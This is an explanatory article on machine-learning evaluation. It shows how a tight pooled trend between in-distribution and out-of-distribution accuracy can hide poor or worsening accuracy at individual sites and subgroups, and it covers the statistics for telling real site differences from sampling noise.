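# Aggregate accuracy trends that hide failures at individual sites and subpopulations

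## What the accuracy trend across models shows, and what it leaves out

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. The test examples often come from many places, and a model can have respectable overall accuracy while doing very poorly at one of them. For *WILDS*, a collection of ten benchmark datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image classifier to sort satellite images into 62 categories of building or land use. It got 55.3% right on recent images from the Americas and 32.8% on recent images from Africa. The dataset has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, so errors on African images have less effect on overall accuracy.

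More encouragingly, research has also found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have higher accuracy on data from new places. The relationship is sometimes almost perfectly linear, and the satellite images show one of the closest fits. This finding is consistent with failures at individual sites, because the trend measures aggregate accuracy, which can rise even when accuracy at some sites does not.

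*In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same sources as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from different sources or times. The African images above are OOD because of their date, since the classifier had seen Africa in training, but only in images from before 2013. A *site* is a single source of data, such as a camera location, a world region or a hospital (machine-learning papers say "domain"). A *subgroup* is a set of cases that share a property, such as chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. It can span several sites, and it exists whether or not anyone has labelled it. *Pooled accuracy* is the share of correct answers among the test examples from all sites combined.

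### Measuring the trend

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for the trend. They train many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the length of training and the random seed. They test each model on held-out data from that source (in-distribution, or ID) and on data from somewhere else (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They then plot each model as a dot, with ID score on the horizontal axis and OOD score on the vertical, and fit a straight line. The study covers more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks.

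Three of their datasets come from real applications and recur throughout the research on individual sites. In iWildCam, the model identifies species in photographs from 48 automatic wildlife cameras not used in training. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is the satellite collection, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model predicts whether a patch from a hospital not used in training contains tumour.

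Both axes of the plot have a stretched scale. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line in plain percentages would sooner or later run off the end. Miller and colleagues therefore pass each accuracy through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, written Φ⁻¹. On this *probit scale* 50% sits at 0, 80% at 0.84, 90% at 1.28 and 99% at 2.33. The step from 95% to 99% covers more distance (0.68) than the step from 50% to 70% (0.52), which suits the common experience that the last errors are the hardest to remove. *Accuracy on the line* is then the finding that, for one pair of test sets and many models,

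Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

with the same intercept a and slope b for every model. Take a = −0.5 and b = 1. A model with 80% ID accuracy gets 63% OOD, one with 90% gets 78%, and one with 95% gets 87%. Every model loses accuracy in the new place, but it loses a predictable amount.

Miller and colleagues prove that such a line arises in a toy model. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds with centres at +μ and −μ and spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ separates them. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / ‖θ‖σ), so its probit is the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, in units of the spread. In the new data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. The new probit accuracy equals α/γ times the old one, plus a term for the overlap between θ and Δ. Two unrelated directions hardly overlap when the number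 of dimensions d is large, so the extra term shrinks like 1/√d and the relationship approaches a line of slope α/γ.

The proof requires Δ to be unrelated to anything the models have learned. If a site differs from the training data in exactly the feature that the better models rely on, this condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also does not imply that α and γ are the same at two different sites.

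*R-squared* (R²) is the usual measure of how tightly the dots fit the line, which is separate from the line's slope. It is the share of the variance in OOD scores across models that the line accounts for, and it ranges from 0, where the line explains none of the variance, to 1, where every dot lies on the line. The square root of 1 − R² may be easier to interpret, since it gives the scatter around the line as a fraction of the original scatter in OOD scores. That fraction is 13% for R² = 0.984, 34% for 0.881, and 68% for 0.536.

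Of those three values, one is for FMoW and two are for iWildCam. FMoW gave 0.984 over 162 models, close to the 0.99 and above that Miller and colleagues found on careful reconstructions of standard image benchmarks. On FMoW and several of the benchmarks, longer training, other settings or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. iWildCam gave 0.881 for 66 models with earlier training on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and only 0.536 for 63 models trained from scratch, which followed a different line. Camelyon17 gave about 0.40, and Miller and colleagues report it as an exception. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), a follow-up on predicting OOD accuracy, treats a trend as strong from 0.95 upward and as weak at 0.75 or below. By that standard, the iWildCam trend for models trained from scratch is weak, and the other falls between the two thresholds.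 Miller and colleagues nonetheless list iWildCam among the datasets with "precise linear trends", although neither of its trends is as tight as that label suggests.

Some of the looseness probably comes from measurement. The iWildCam score is macro F1 rather than accuracy. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct, and macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight for every species. Many species have ten or fewer photographs in the test set, so a few lucky guesses can change a model's position on the plot. The correlation also depends on the ID test set. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker correlation with an earlier version of the dataset, in which training and ID test images sometimes came from the same burst of photographs.

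### From a line to a claim about robustness

People infer from these plots that making a model better on familiar data will also make it better on unfamiliar data, with no special effort. Miller and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that improving ID performance "reliably improves" OOD performance, and that where the trend holds, choosing a model for a shifted setting reduces to choosing the one with the best ID score. They also call these implications conditional and describe the shifts where they found no clear linear trend.

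Researchers often go further and take the trend as evidence that spurious correlations, features that help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere, are rare in practice, according to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news report on the same work, describes the accepted view as being that models keep their order from best to worst when they move to a new setting. Researchers also still use the plots to evaluate models. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), for example, evaluates a type of classifier by whether it gets higher OOD accuracy than ordinary models with the same ID accuracy.

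Someone who installs a model at one hospital needs a statement about that hospital. For a site s it would have to read

Φ⁻¹(accuracy at s) ≈ aₛ + bₛ · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

with an intercept and a slope of the site's own. Robustness follows capability at s if bₛ is clearly above zero and the models stay close to the line. Whether a given model is good enough to use there depends on aₛ as well, since a line can rise steadily and still be too low at the ID accuracy that the best available models reach. Pooled accuracy is an average over sites, weighted by their numbers of examples, so a single pooled line does not settle aₛ or bₛ for any of them.

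### Level differences and trend differences

A site has a *level difference* when a model is less accurate there than at other sites. It has a *trend difference* when, as ID accuracy rises across models, accuracy at that site rises more slowly than at other sites, stays flat, or falls. The invented numbers below give the accuracy of three models at three sites.

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
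|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Ordinary site (a = −0.2, b = 1) | 74% | 86% | 93% |
| Site with a level difference (a = −1.0, b = 1) | 44% | 61% | 74% |
| Site with a trend difference (a = 0.47, b = 0.2) | 74% | 77% | 79% |

Every model does badly at the site with the level difference, so testing any one of them there would expose the problem. Better models do improve accuracy at that site, where the strong model beats the weak one by 30 points. The problem at the site with the trend difference is easier to miss. The weak model does as well there as at the ordinary site, so a check at that stage would find nothing wrong. Accuracy falls behind the ordinary site only as the models improve, and the gap reaches 14 points for the strong model.

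The two sites also differ in how much general improvement can help. Suppose a user needs 90% accuracy. At the site with the level difference, a model would need 98.9% ID accuracy, which is demanding but conceivable. At the site with the trend difference, it would need more than 99.99%, so in practice general improvement will never be enough and someone has to work on the site itself. If the slope were negative, each upgrade would lower accuracy at the site.

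Comparing slopes in percentage points can mislead. The site with the level difference gained 30 points and the ordinary site gained 19, although both have a slope of 1 on the probit scale. The first site gained more only because it started nearer the middle of the accuracy range, where the same step on the probit scale corresponds to more percentage points.

Differences in accuracy between subgroups or sites are easy to find in published results. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), where the subgroups are news topics, reports a fake-news detector with 88.65% accuracy overall, 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science. Two other detectors in that comparison are almost tied overall, at 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracies on their worst topics differ by 2.7 points. In medicine, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a trial of 41 models for outlining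 tumours in scans, at 32 institutions on six continents. Most models did well at a large share of the institutions and worse at several. Even the top-ranked model had failures, both at institutions that had supplied training data and at others that had not.

For the satellite images in FMoW, Miller and colleagues fitted the line between ID and OOD accuracy twice, once using average OOD accuracy and once using accuracy in the worst region, which was generally Africa. R² was at least 0.98 both times. Models with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate in the worst region, but that region still lagged, so a close linear fit is not evidence against an accuracy gap between regions.

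Differences in trend take more work to establish because they require scoring many models at each site separately. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) scored 98 vision models on DollarStreet, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world. Accuracy over the whole set followed ImageNet accuracy closely (R² = 0.93). But accuracy improved almost twice as fast on the European photographs as on the African ones, and the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

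That looks like a trend difference of the kind in the table, with accuracy in Africa rising but too slowly. However, the slopes are in percentage points, and scores on DollarStreet are low; one vision transformer that Richards and colleagues examined got only 23% right. When scores are this low, a constant gap on the probit scale widens in percentage points as models improve. Two regions at 10% and 4%, for example, would move to 50% and 32% with the same slope on the probit scale. On GeoDE, another worldwide set of object photographs with higher scores, Richards and colleagues found that regions improved at much more similar rates. Some of the African shortfall on DollarStreet may therefore be a level difference that looks like a trend difference when measured in percentage points.

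The trend can also reverse within a subset of the data, so that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Across all the photographs from one wildlife camera location, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89, but Salaudeen and colleagues searched those photographs and picked out 1,000 on which it was −0.77.

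## How averaging over sites produces one clean trend

Better models can do worse on some images while doing better on the test set as a whole, because accuracy on the whole set is an average. Suppose site s supplies a share wₛ of the test examples and a model gets a fraction Aₛ of them right. With k sites, the model's pooled accuracy is

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ,

and the shares add up to 1. If a site supplies 2% of the images, a model could go from getting all of them right to getting none right and lose only two points overall.

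### The pooled slope is an average of the site slopes

Write mₛ for the least-squares slope of accuracy at site s on ID accuracy, with both in plain percentages (unlike bₛ, the slope on the probit scale). It equals the covariance of the two accuracies across models, divided by the variance of ID accuracy. The covariance with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, so the pooled slope is

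m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ.

This is exact if all models answer the same test examples, because the weights are then the same for each model. The dots for a site can be far from any line.

Suppose ten sites are the same size. At nine of them, accuracy rises by 0.9 points for every point gained in ID accuracy, and at the tenth it falls by 0.5. When ID accuracy goes from 70% to 90%, the nine sites gain 18 points each and the tenth loses 10. Pooled accuracy gains (9 × 18 − 10)/10 = 15.2 points, a slope of 0.76. The pooled slope would be the same if all ten sites had a slope of 0.76, so someone who sees only the pooled slope can't tell that one site is getting worse.

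The pooled slope stays positive even when many more sites fail. With six sites at −0.5 and four at 0.9, it is still 0.06, and it turns negative only when a seventh site fails. A small failing site is even harder to notice. If the tenth site supplied only 2% of the images, the pooled slope would be 0.87, compared with 0.90 if no site failed.

Something close to this happens in real data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models on 71,433 chest X-rays from one hospital system and searched for images on which better models do worse. ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over all the X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 (77%). For the pooled slope to be positive, the slope on the other 23% must be more than about three times as steep as the decline on the selected images. This figure is approximate because the correlations are on the probit scale. Random selections of images kept the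 strong positive correlation because a random sample contains roughly the same mixture as the pool, so testing on one does not help to find the problem.

On the probit scale, the slope identity holds only approximately, because the probit of an average is not the average of the probits. For a small improvement, the slope at site s has weight wₛφ(zₛ)/φ(z) in the pooled slope, where φ is the normal density, zₛ is the probit accuracy at the site and z is the probit accuracy of the pool. The density is largest at 0, which corresponds to 50% accuracy, so sites with accuracy near 50% count most for their size. For two equal sites with accuracies of 60% and 95%, the weights are 0.644 and 0.172. These sum to about 0.82, so the pooled slope at that point is about 0.82 even if both sites have a probit slope of 1.

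### Dilution and Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship found across a whole dataset reverses within the groups that make it up. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes an invented example in which study hours and grades have a correlation of 0.63 across all students but about −0.96 within each group. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) points out that a regression slope can likewise be positive when the analysis ignores the groups and negative when it accounts for them.

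A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest members, so the pooled slope for the ten sites above can be positive only if at least one site has a positive slope. The nine rising sites hide the failing one in the pooled trend, which still correctly describes the average. In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues called the positive correlation "often an artifact" of aggregation, but the published abstract uses "can be". The softer wording fits the arithmetic better because a rising pooled trend does show that accuracy improves at one or more sites.

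Pooling different families of models can fully reverse a trend. Suppose three models trained from scratch have ID accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%, and accuracies of 50%, 48% and 46% at some site. Three pretrained models have ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%, and accuracies of 70%, 68% and 66% at the same site. The slope within each family is −0.4, but a line fitted through all six models has a slope of +0.8, because pretraining raises both accuracies. The slope identity does not rule this out, because it concerns averaging over sites for a fixed set of models, and this reversal needs only one site.

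In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) studied image classifiers from a contest on predicting how well networks generalise. They computed a statistic called Alpha from each network's weights alone. In one set of 54 networks, Alpha fell as accuracy rose among networks of the same depth, but it rose with accuracy when they pooled all depths. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem on iWildCam by fitting separate lines to pretrained models and to models trained from scratch.

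Reversals can also occur when models are tested on different examples. Suppose model A gets 80% right at an easy site and 50% at a hard one, and model B gets 78% and 48%. If 80% of A's test images come from the hard site and 80% of B's come from the easy one, A scores 56% overall and B scores 72%. B looks 16 points better although it is worse at both sites. Comparing accuracies that different hospitals measured on their own patients carries this risk.

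The choice of score matters too, because the identity requires an average with fixed weights. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, a study of training objectives for language tasks, work out which scores are plain averages over examples. Accuracy is one, because every example adds exactly 1 to the denominator. Precision, the share of a model's positive identifications that are correct, is not, because the denominator depends on how many identifications the model makes. F1 has the same problem. Here is an invented case with one species and two cameras:

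| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 1, 400 photographs of the species | 400 identifications, 340 correct: F1 = 0.85 | 400 identifications, 336 correct: F1 = 0.84 |
| Camera 2, 100 photographs of the species | 900 identifications, 100 correct: F1 = 0.20 | 10 identifications, 10 correct: F1 = 0.18 |
| Both cameras pooled | F1 = 0.49 | F1 = 0.76 |

Model A has a higher F1 than model B at each camera but a much lower F1 overall. Model A's 800 false identifications at camera 2 give that camera a large weight in its pooled score, while model B makes few identifications there. The iWildCam score, macro F1, is an average of such pooled F1 values, so the slope identity does not strictly apply to the iWildCam trend. The identity also does not hold for AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one, because pooling adds comparisons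 between patients from different hospitals. When disease rates differ between hospitals, these comparisons can inflate the pooled AUROC.

### Why the pooled line is tighter than the site lines

Pooling also brings the dots closer to the line. A model that is unusually good with night photographs may do better than its ID accuracy predicts at one camera and worse at another. If such deviations are unrelated from camera to camera, they mostly cancel in the average.

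To see how much difference this makes, rescale the scores so that ID accuracy has variance 1 across models. Suppose that every site has a slope of 1 and that the models scatter around each site's line with variance 1. At a single site, the line accounts for half the variance, so R² is 0.50. Averaging k equal sites leaves the slope at 1 and divides the variance of the scatter by k, which gives

R² = 1/(1 + 1/k) = k/(k + 1).

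When accuracy is averaged over 48 sites, the number of cameras in the iWildCam test, R² is 0.98. The scatter around the line falls from 71% of the spread in OOD scores at a single site to 14% of the spread in the averaged scores. The pooled plot would show a nearly perfect line, although ID accuracy is a mediocre guide to accuracy at each camera.

The pooled correlation in this example is 0.99, and the correlation at each site is 0.71. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls it an "amalgamation paradox" when an association is stronger, or weaker, in the aggregate than in every part. Averaging over sites can easily have this effect on correlations and R², but not on slopes.

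Deviations cancel less when one site supplies much of the data. If one camera supplied half of the photographs and the other 47 shared the rest equally, the pooled scatter would be about the same as with four equal cameras, and R² would be 0.80. Deviations that all sites share do not cancel. If a fifth of the variance of the scatter were common to all 48 cameras, R² would be 0.82, and adding cameras could not raise it above 0.83. A high pooled R² is therefore good evidence that models do not deviate from the line at all sites at once, but weak evidence about any one site.

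Cancellation does not explain every tight trend. On the satellite images, Miller and colleagues found a similarly tight trend for the worst region alone. The deviations also do not always cancel. The iWildCam trends are looser than we would expect from the calculation, perhaps partly because the F1 scores are noisy. Camelyon17 fits the idea better, since its trend is much looser and its OOD test set comes from a single hospital, with no others to average over. However, the patches come from only ten slides, so sampling error may account for much of the looseness.

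### Where different slopes come from

In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, the probit slope is α/γ, and each site can have its own values of α (how much of the distance between the two classes remains) and γ (how much the spread changes). If a fogged lens halved the distance between the classes and left the spread unchanged, the slope would be 0.5. A model with 90% ID accuracy would then get 74% at that camera, and one with 95% would get 79%. Better models would still do better there, but their accuracy would rise more slowly on the probit scale than it does ID. Since α and γ are both positive, the slope can never be negative.

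A negative slope has to come from the other term in the formula. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy at the site) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ),

where σ is the original spread, β is the size of the extra shift and cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of that shift. Because the theorem takes Δ to be random and independent of the classifier, the cosine has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random point on a sphere in d dimensions, and it exceeds z in size with probability at most 2exp(−dz²/2).

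Miller and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100,000, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ = 0.032 and a slope of 0.7. For these values, the theorem implies that a classifier has a 95% probability of falling within 0.14 of the line on the probit scale, or about four percentage points for a model with 90% ID accuracy. With only 1,000 dimensions, the margin would be ten times as wide, and the theorem would hardly constrain accuracy.

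The line also requires the noise at the new site to have the same shape as the noise in the training data. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding artificial noise to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of correlations as the images. A camera with an unusual sensor could plausibly weaken the trend in this way, even if no model relies on features it should not.

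Dropping the independence condition does more damage. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues pointed the shift directly against the weights of one classifier. According to the formula, this shift lowers the classifier's probit accuracy by 0.47, even though it is only 3% as long as the random shifts. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy would then get 66% right instead of 82%.

They present this as the work of an adversary, but a shortcut feature can have the same effect without one. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature, such as a daylight background for a species that the training cameras mostly photographed by day. At a camera that photographs the species mainly at night, the more a model relies on daylight, the more the shift works against it.

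A small invented example shows how the slope turns negative. A classifier uses two features, the animal and the shortcut, each with class means at +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The squares of its two weights sum to 1. Its probit accuracy is the sum of the weights at sites where the shortcut works as in training, the animal weight alone where the shortcut is missing, and the animal weight minus the shortcut weight where the shortcut is reversed.

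| Weights on animal and shortcut | 1 and 0 | 0.96 and 0.28 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy, and accuracy at sites where the shortcut works | 84% | 89% | 92% |
| Site where the shortcut is missing | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Site where the shortcut points the wrong way | 84% | 75% | 58% |
| Pool of nine sites where it works and one where it points the wrong way | 84% | 88% | 89% |

The classifier with the best ID accuracy relies most on the shortcut, and its accuracy is barely above chance at the site where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Pooled accuracy still rises by more than four points.

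These models differ only in how much they use the shortcut. If they all used it equally and differed in how well they recognised the animal, accuracy would rise at every site. The slope at a site therefore depends on both the site and the set of models. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) shows that, on some real datasets, a more varied selection of models reveals patterns other than the strong positive trend.

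In practice, better models usually improve in both respects, so a shortcut in the training data may not be enough to reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested this with a version of the satellite data in which the region of the world partly predicts the label. They trained more than 400 networks and evaluated them on the ordinary FMoW test set. The trend turned negative when they also corrupted each training label with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until every label was memorised, including the wrong ones. Without the label errors, the trend was positive despite the shortcut. It was also positive, but weaker, for networks that had not fully memorised the faulty labels.

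Their theory suggests that memorised errors matter because a network has to use features unrelated to the task to fit a wrong label. Small weights on many such features can add up to a large loss of accuracy if the shift changes those features in a harmful direction. In their simulations with label errors, more data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

Standard test sets seldom show a negative trend. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the line, so they suggest that these datasets do not test for shortcuts at all. A dataset may instead include sites where the shortcut fails, but too few images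 from those sites to change the pooled trend, as in the last row of the table above.

### When the relationship is a curve

So far each site has had a single slope, but the slope can also change as models improve. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 image classifiers on each of six datasets with a majority and a minority subgroup. In three of the datasets, the label correlates with an irrelevant feature, such as the setting, that models can use as a shortcut. In one, for example, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. The other three datasets have a rare minority subgroup but no such correlation.

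Liang and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on the minority against their accuracy on the majority and found that the points fell along a curve. On the probit scale, the trend was linear for datasets without a shortcut, in agreement with Miller and colleagues, but remained curved for datasets with one. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

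Averaging can also hide this decline in minority accuracy. In their basic set-up, the majority makes up 90% of the training distribution and half of the OOD test set. If the majority gains 10 points and the minority loses 4, ID accuracy rises 8.6 points and OOD accuracy rises 3. OOD accuracy falls only when the minority loses more than the majority gains.

An experiment tested whether the shortcut was responsible by varying its strength while keeping the training set at 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. The task was to tell whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or by land. The relationship curved more when being a vehicle was more strongly correlated with moving by air.

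Liang and colleagues also prove a formula for the accuracy gap between two subgroups when images of a given class look alike in both. The gap is proportional to the difference in class mix between the subgroups, multiplied by the difference between the model's accuracies on the two classes. Suppose the classes are air and land, the subgroups are vehicles and animals, and there are equally many air and land photographs. If vehicles make up 90% of the air photographs and 30% of the land ones, three quarters of the vehicles are in air photographs, compared with one eighth of the animals. A model that classifies 90% of air photographs and 70% of land photographs correctly, whether they show vehicles or animals, will have 85% accuracy on vehicles and 72.5% on animals.

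Part of the curvature may arise because a model can trade accuracy on one class for accuracy on the other by changing how readily it answers "air", and this trade-off usually follows a curve. Liang and colleagues describe this explanation as simplified, since different models need not lie on the same trade-off curve. Because of the curvature, the slope at a site with an unusual mix of classes can depend on which models someone tests. A trend measured on weak models may flatten or reverse among stronger ones.

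## Telling a real difference between sites from sampling noise

A model's measured accuracy at a site depends on which images the tester happened to collect there. Testing a model on 100 images from a wildlife camera shows how it did on those 100, but the tester wants to know how it would do on all the images the camera might take. A low score may occur because the site is difficult or because the sample happened to include unusually many hard images.

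If the n test images are independent and the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 80% and 100 images, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give an accuracy between 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

The tester doesn't know p, so the simplest method, the Wald interval, puts the measured accuracy into the formula instead and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. It works badly in small samples. If a model gets all 20 images right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. In simulations of small clinical subgroups, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that Wald intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

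Miller and colleagues instead put a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution, around most of the accuracies in their plots. The interval contains every possible true accuracy for which the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed and the probability of a count at least as low are both at least 2.5%. It runs from 83% to 100% for 20 correct out of 20, from 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100, and from 44% to 97% for 8 out of 10. If the images are independent, the interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

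Some sites are too small to support a conclusion. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, trained models to recognise Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. The AUROC was 0.882 for 133 participants from three sites. When they trained and tested only on the 35 participants from one site, it was 0.668, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.836. Chance is 0.5, so at that site the method could be useless or fairly good. (The pooled figure is hard to interpret too, because one of the other sites supplied only patients and the other only healthy controls.)

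### The lowest of many scores

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% at each of 48 sites, and someone tests it on 100 independent images from each. Because of sampling noise alone, the expected score at the lowest-scoring site is about 71%, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 18 points.

A confidence interval around the lowest score does not reliably show whether that site is worse than the others. Suppose 48 sites all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on 100 cases. There is a 62% chance that at least one site scores 71% or less. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 71 correct out of 100 runs from 61% to just under 80%, so it excludes the true accuracy. A 95% interval is reliable for a site chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because its score was the lowest.

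For satellite images, Miller and colleagues compute the interval for whichever region has the lowest accuracy, which they call a heuristic. This probably does little harm with only five regions. If the model were equally accurate in all five, the lowest score would on average be about 1.2 standard errors below the true accuracy. With 2,000 images per region, a standard error is about one point, so chance could not plausibly produce the gap of more than 20 points between the Americas and Africa.

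Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem affects other summaries of how much performance differs between groups. In their simulations, all six measures they examined, including the gap between the best and worst group, the largest deviation from the mean, and the variance, exaggerated the true differences. When they divided 5,000 people into more groups, the exaggeration grew because each group was smaller. Splitting images by 48 cameras can therefore show larger gaps than splitting the same images by five regions, even if true accuracy varies as much between cameras as between regions.

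Lum and colleagues show that the expected variance of the measured accuracies equals the variance of the true accuracies plus the average squared standard error. With 48 equally accurate sites and a standard error of 4 points, the measured variance would be about 16 even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes this bias, a correction William Cochran introduced in 1954.

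### Images that come in bursts

So far we have treated the images as independent, but a wildlife camera often takes several photographs of the same animal within seconds. If the model misidentifies the animal in one, it will probably misidentify it in the next. The site's images then provide less information than the same number of independent images would.

For bursts of m images, where ρ is the correlation between the model's success on two images from the same burst, the variance of the measured accuracy increases by a factor called the *design effect*:

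design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent images that would be equally informative. For 100 images in bursts of 10 with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 18. The standard error at 80% accuracy rises from 4 points to about 9. Among 48 equally good sites, the expected lowest score falls from 71% to about 59%.

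Longer bursts barely increase the effective sample size. Extending the ten bursts from 10 images to 100 would give 1,000 images but raise the effective sample size only from 18 to 20. Adding ten more bursts of 10 images instead would double it to 36.

The same arithmetic applies to Camelyon17, whose ten OOD slides supply 85,054 test patches. If the correlation between patches from the same slide were just 0.1, the patches would carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error at 80% accuracy would then be 4 points, whereas the binomial formula gives 0.14.

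Miller and colleagues suspected that such correlations could weaken a trend across models, and tested this on photographs of airplanes and cats. They took a set number of photographs per class from each of two test sets, CIFAR-10 and its reconstruction CIFAR-10.2, and randomly altered them to make two new test sets of 10,000 images each. With one or two originals per class, a line fit the models' scores on the two new sets very poorly. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew into the hundreds.

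They then did the same to the training data, making 50,000 training images from a few originals. With only two originals per class, R² was still 0.89. A likely reason is that a model trained on few originals is less accurate on both test sets, which moves it down along the trend line, and a full test set still gives a good estimate of its accuracy. Testing on few originals gives poor estimates for every model, so a loose trend at a site may mean only that the site has few independent images.

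The interval can be computed without knowing ρ. The *cluster bootstrap* draws whole bursts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Clustered standard errors give a similar interval using a formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as a sliding scale between treating every item as independent and treating each cluster as a single observation. Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters, and ten slides are too few.

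Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, used the cluster bootstrap to compare models on wildlife photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. On 9,056 photographs from Malawi, a regional model called DeepFaune-SSA had 89.7% accuracy, with an interval from 88.0% to 91.1%. That interval is about 2.5 times as wide as it would be if the photographs were independent, so they give about as much precision as 1,500 independent ones. The effective sample size also depends on the model. SpeciesNet, a global model, had 34.2% accuracy on the same photographs, with an interval from 30.3% to 38.1%, which is the precision expected from fewer than 600 independent photographs. This is probably because SpeciesNet fails repeatedly on the same species at the same cameras.

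The right cluster to resample depends on the question. To estimate accuracy at one camera, a tester should resample bursts from that camera. To estimate accuracy across a region's cameras, including ones not in the test, the tester should resample whole cameras. Fergus did this for Kenya and Malawi, but the Namibian data did not identify the cameras, so he resampled image sequences instead. The Namibian intervals may be too narrow because the calculation treats different sequences from the same camera as independent.

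Ignoring clusters can change a conclusion. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and gender appeared to interact, so that the error rate for Black men, for example, was not just the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. When they first averaged the results for each speaker, race and gender still mattered separately, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared.

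### Testing whether sites differ at all

*Cochran's Q* compares the spread of the measured accuracies with the spread that noise alone would produce. For each site, take the difference between its accuracy Aₛ and the mean Ā, divide by the site's standard error, and square the result. Q is the sum over all k sites:

Q = Σ (Aₛ − Ā)² / SEₛ²,

where Ā gives more weight to sites with smaller standard errors. If the sites do not differ, Q is about k − 1 on average. With 48 sites, it exceeds 64 only 5% of the time. *I-squared* (I²) is (Q − (k − 1))/Q, or zero if that is negative, and estimates the share of the observed variance that noise does not explain.

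Suppose the 48 accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows what this implies in two cases, one where each site's 100 images are independent and one where they come in the bursts described above. The text below explains the last two rows.

| | Independent images | Bursts of 10, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at each site | 4 points | 9.4 points |
| Q (5% threshold: 64) | 294 | 53 |
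| I² | 84% | 12% |
| Estimated standard deviation of true accuracies | 9.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Best estimate for a site that scored 60% | 63% | 78% |

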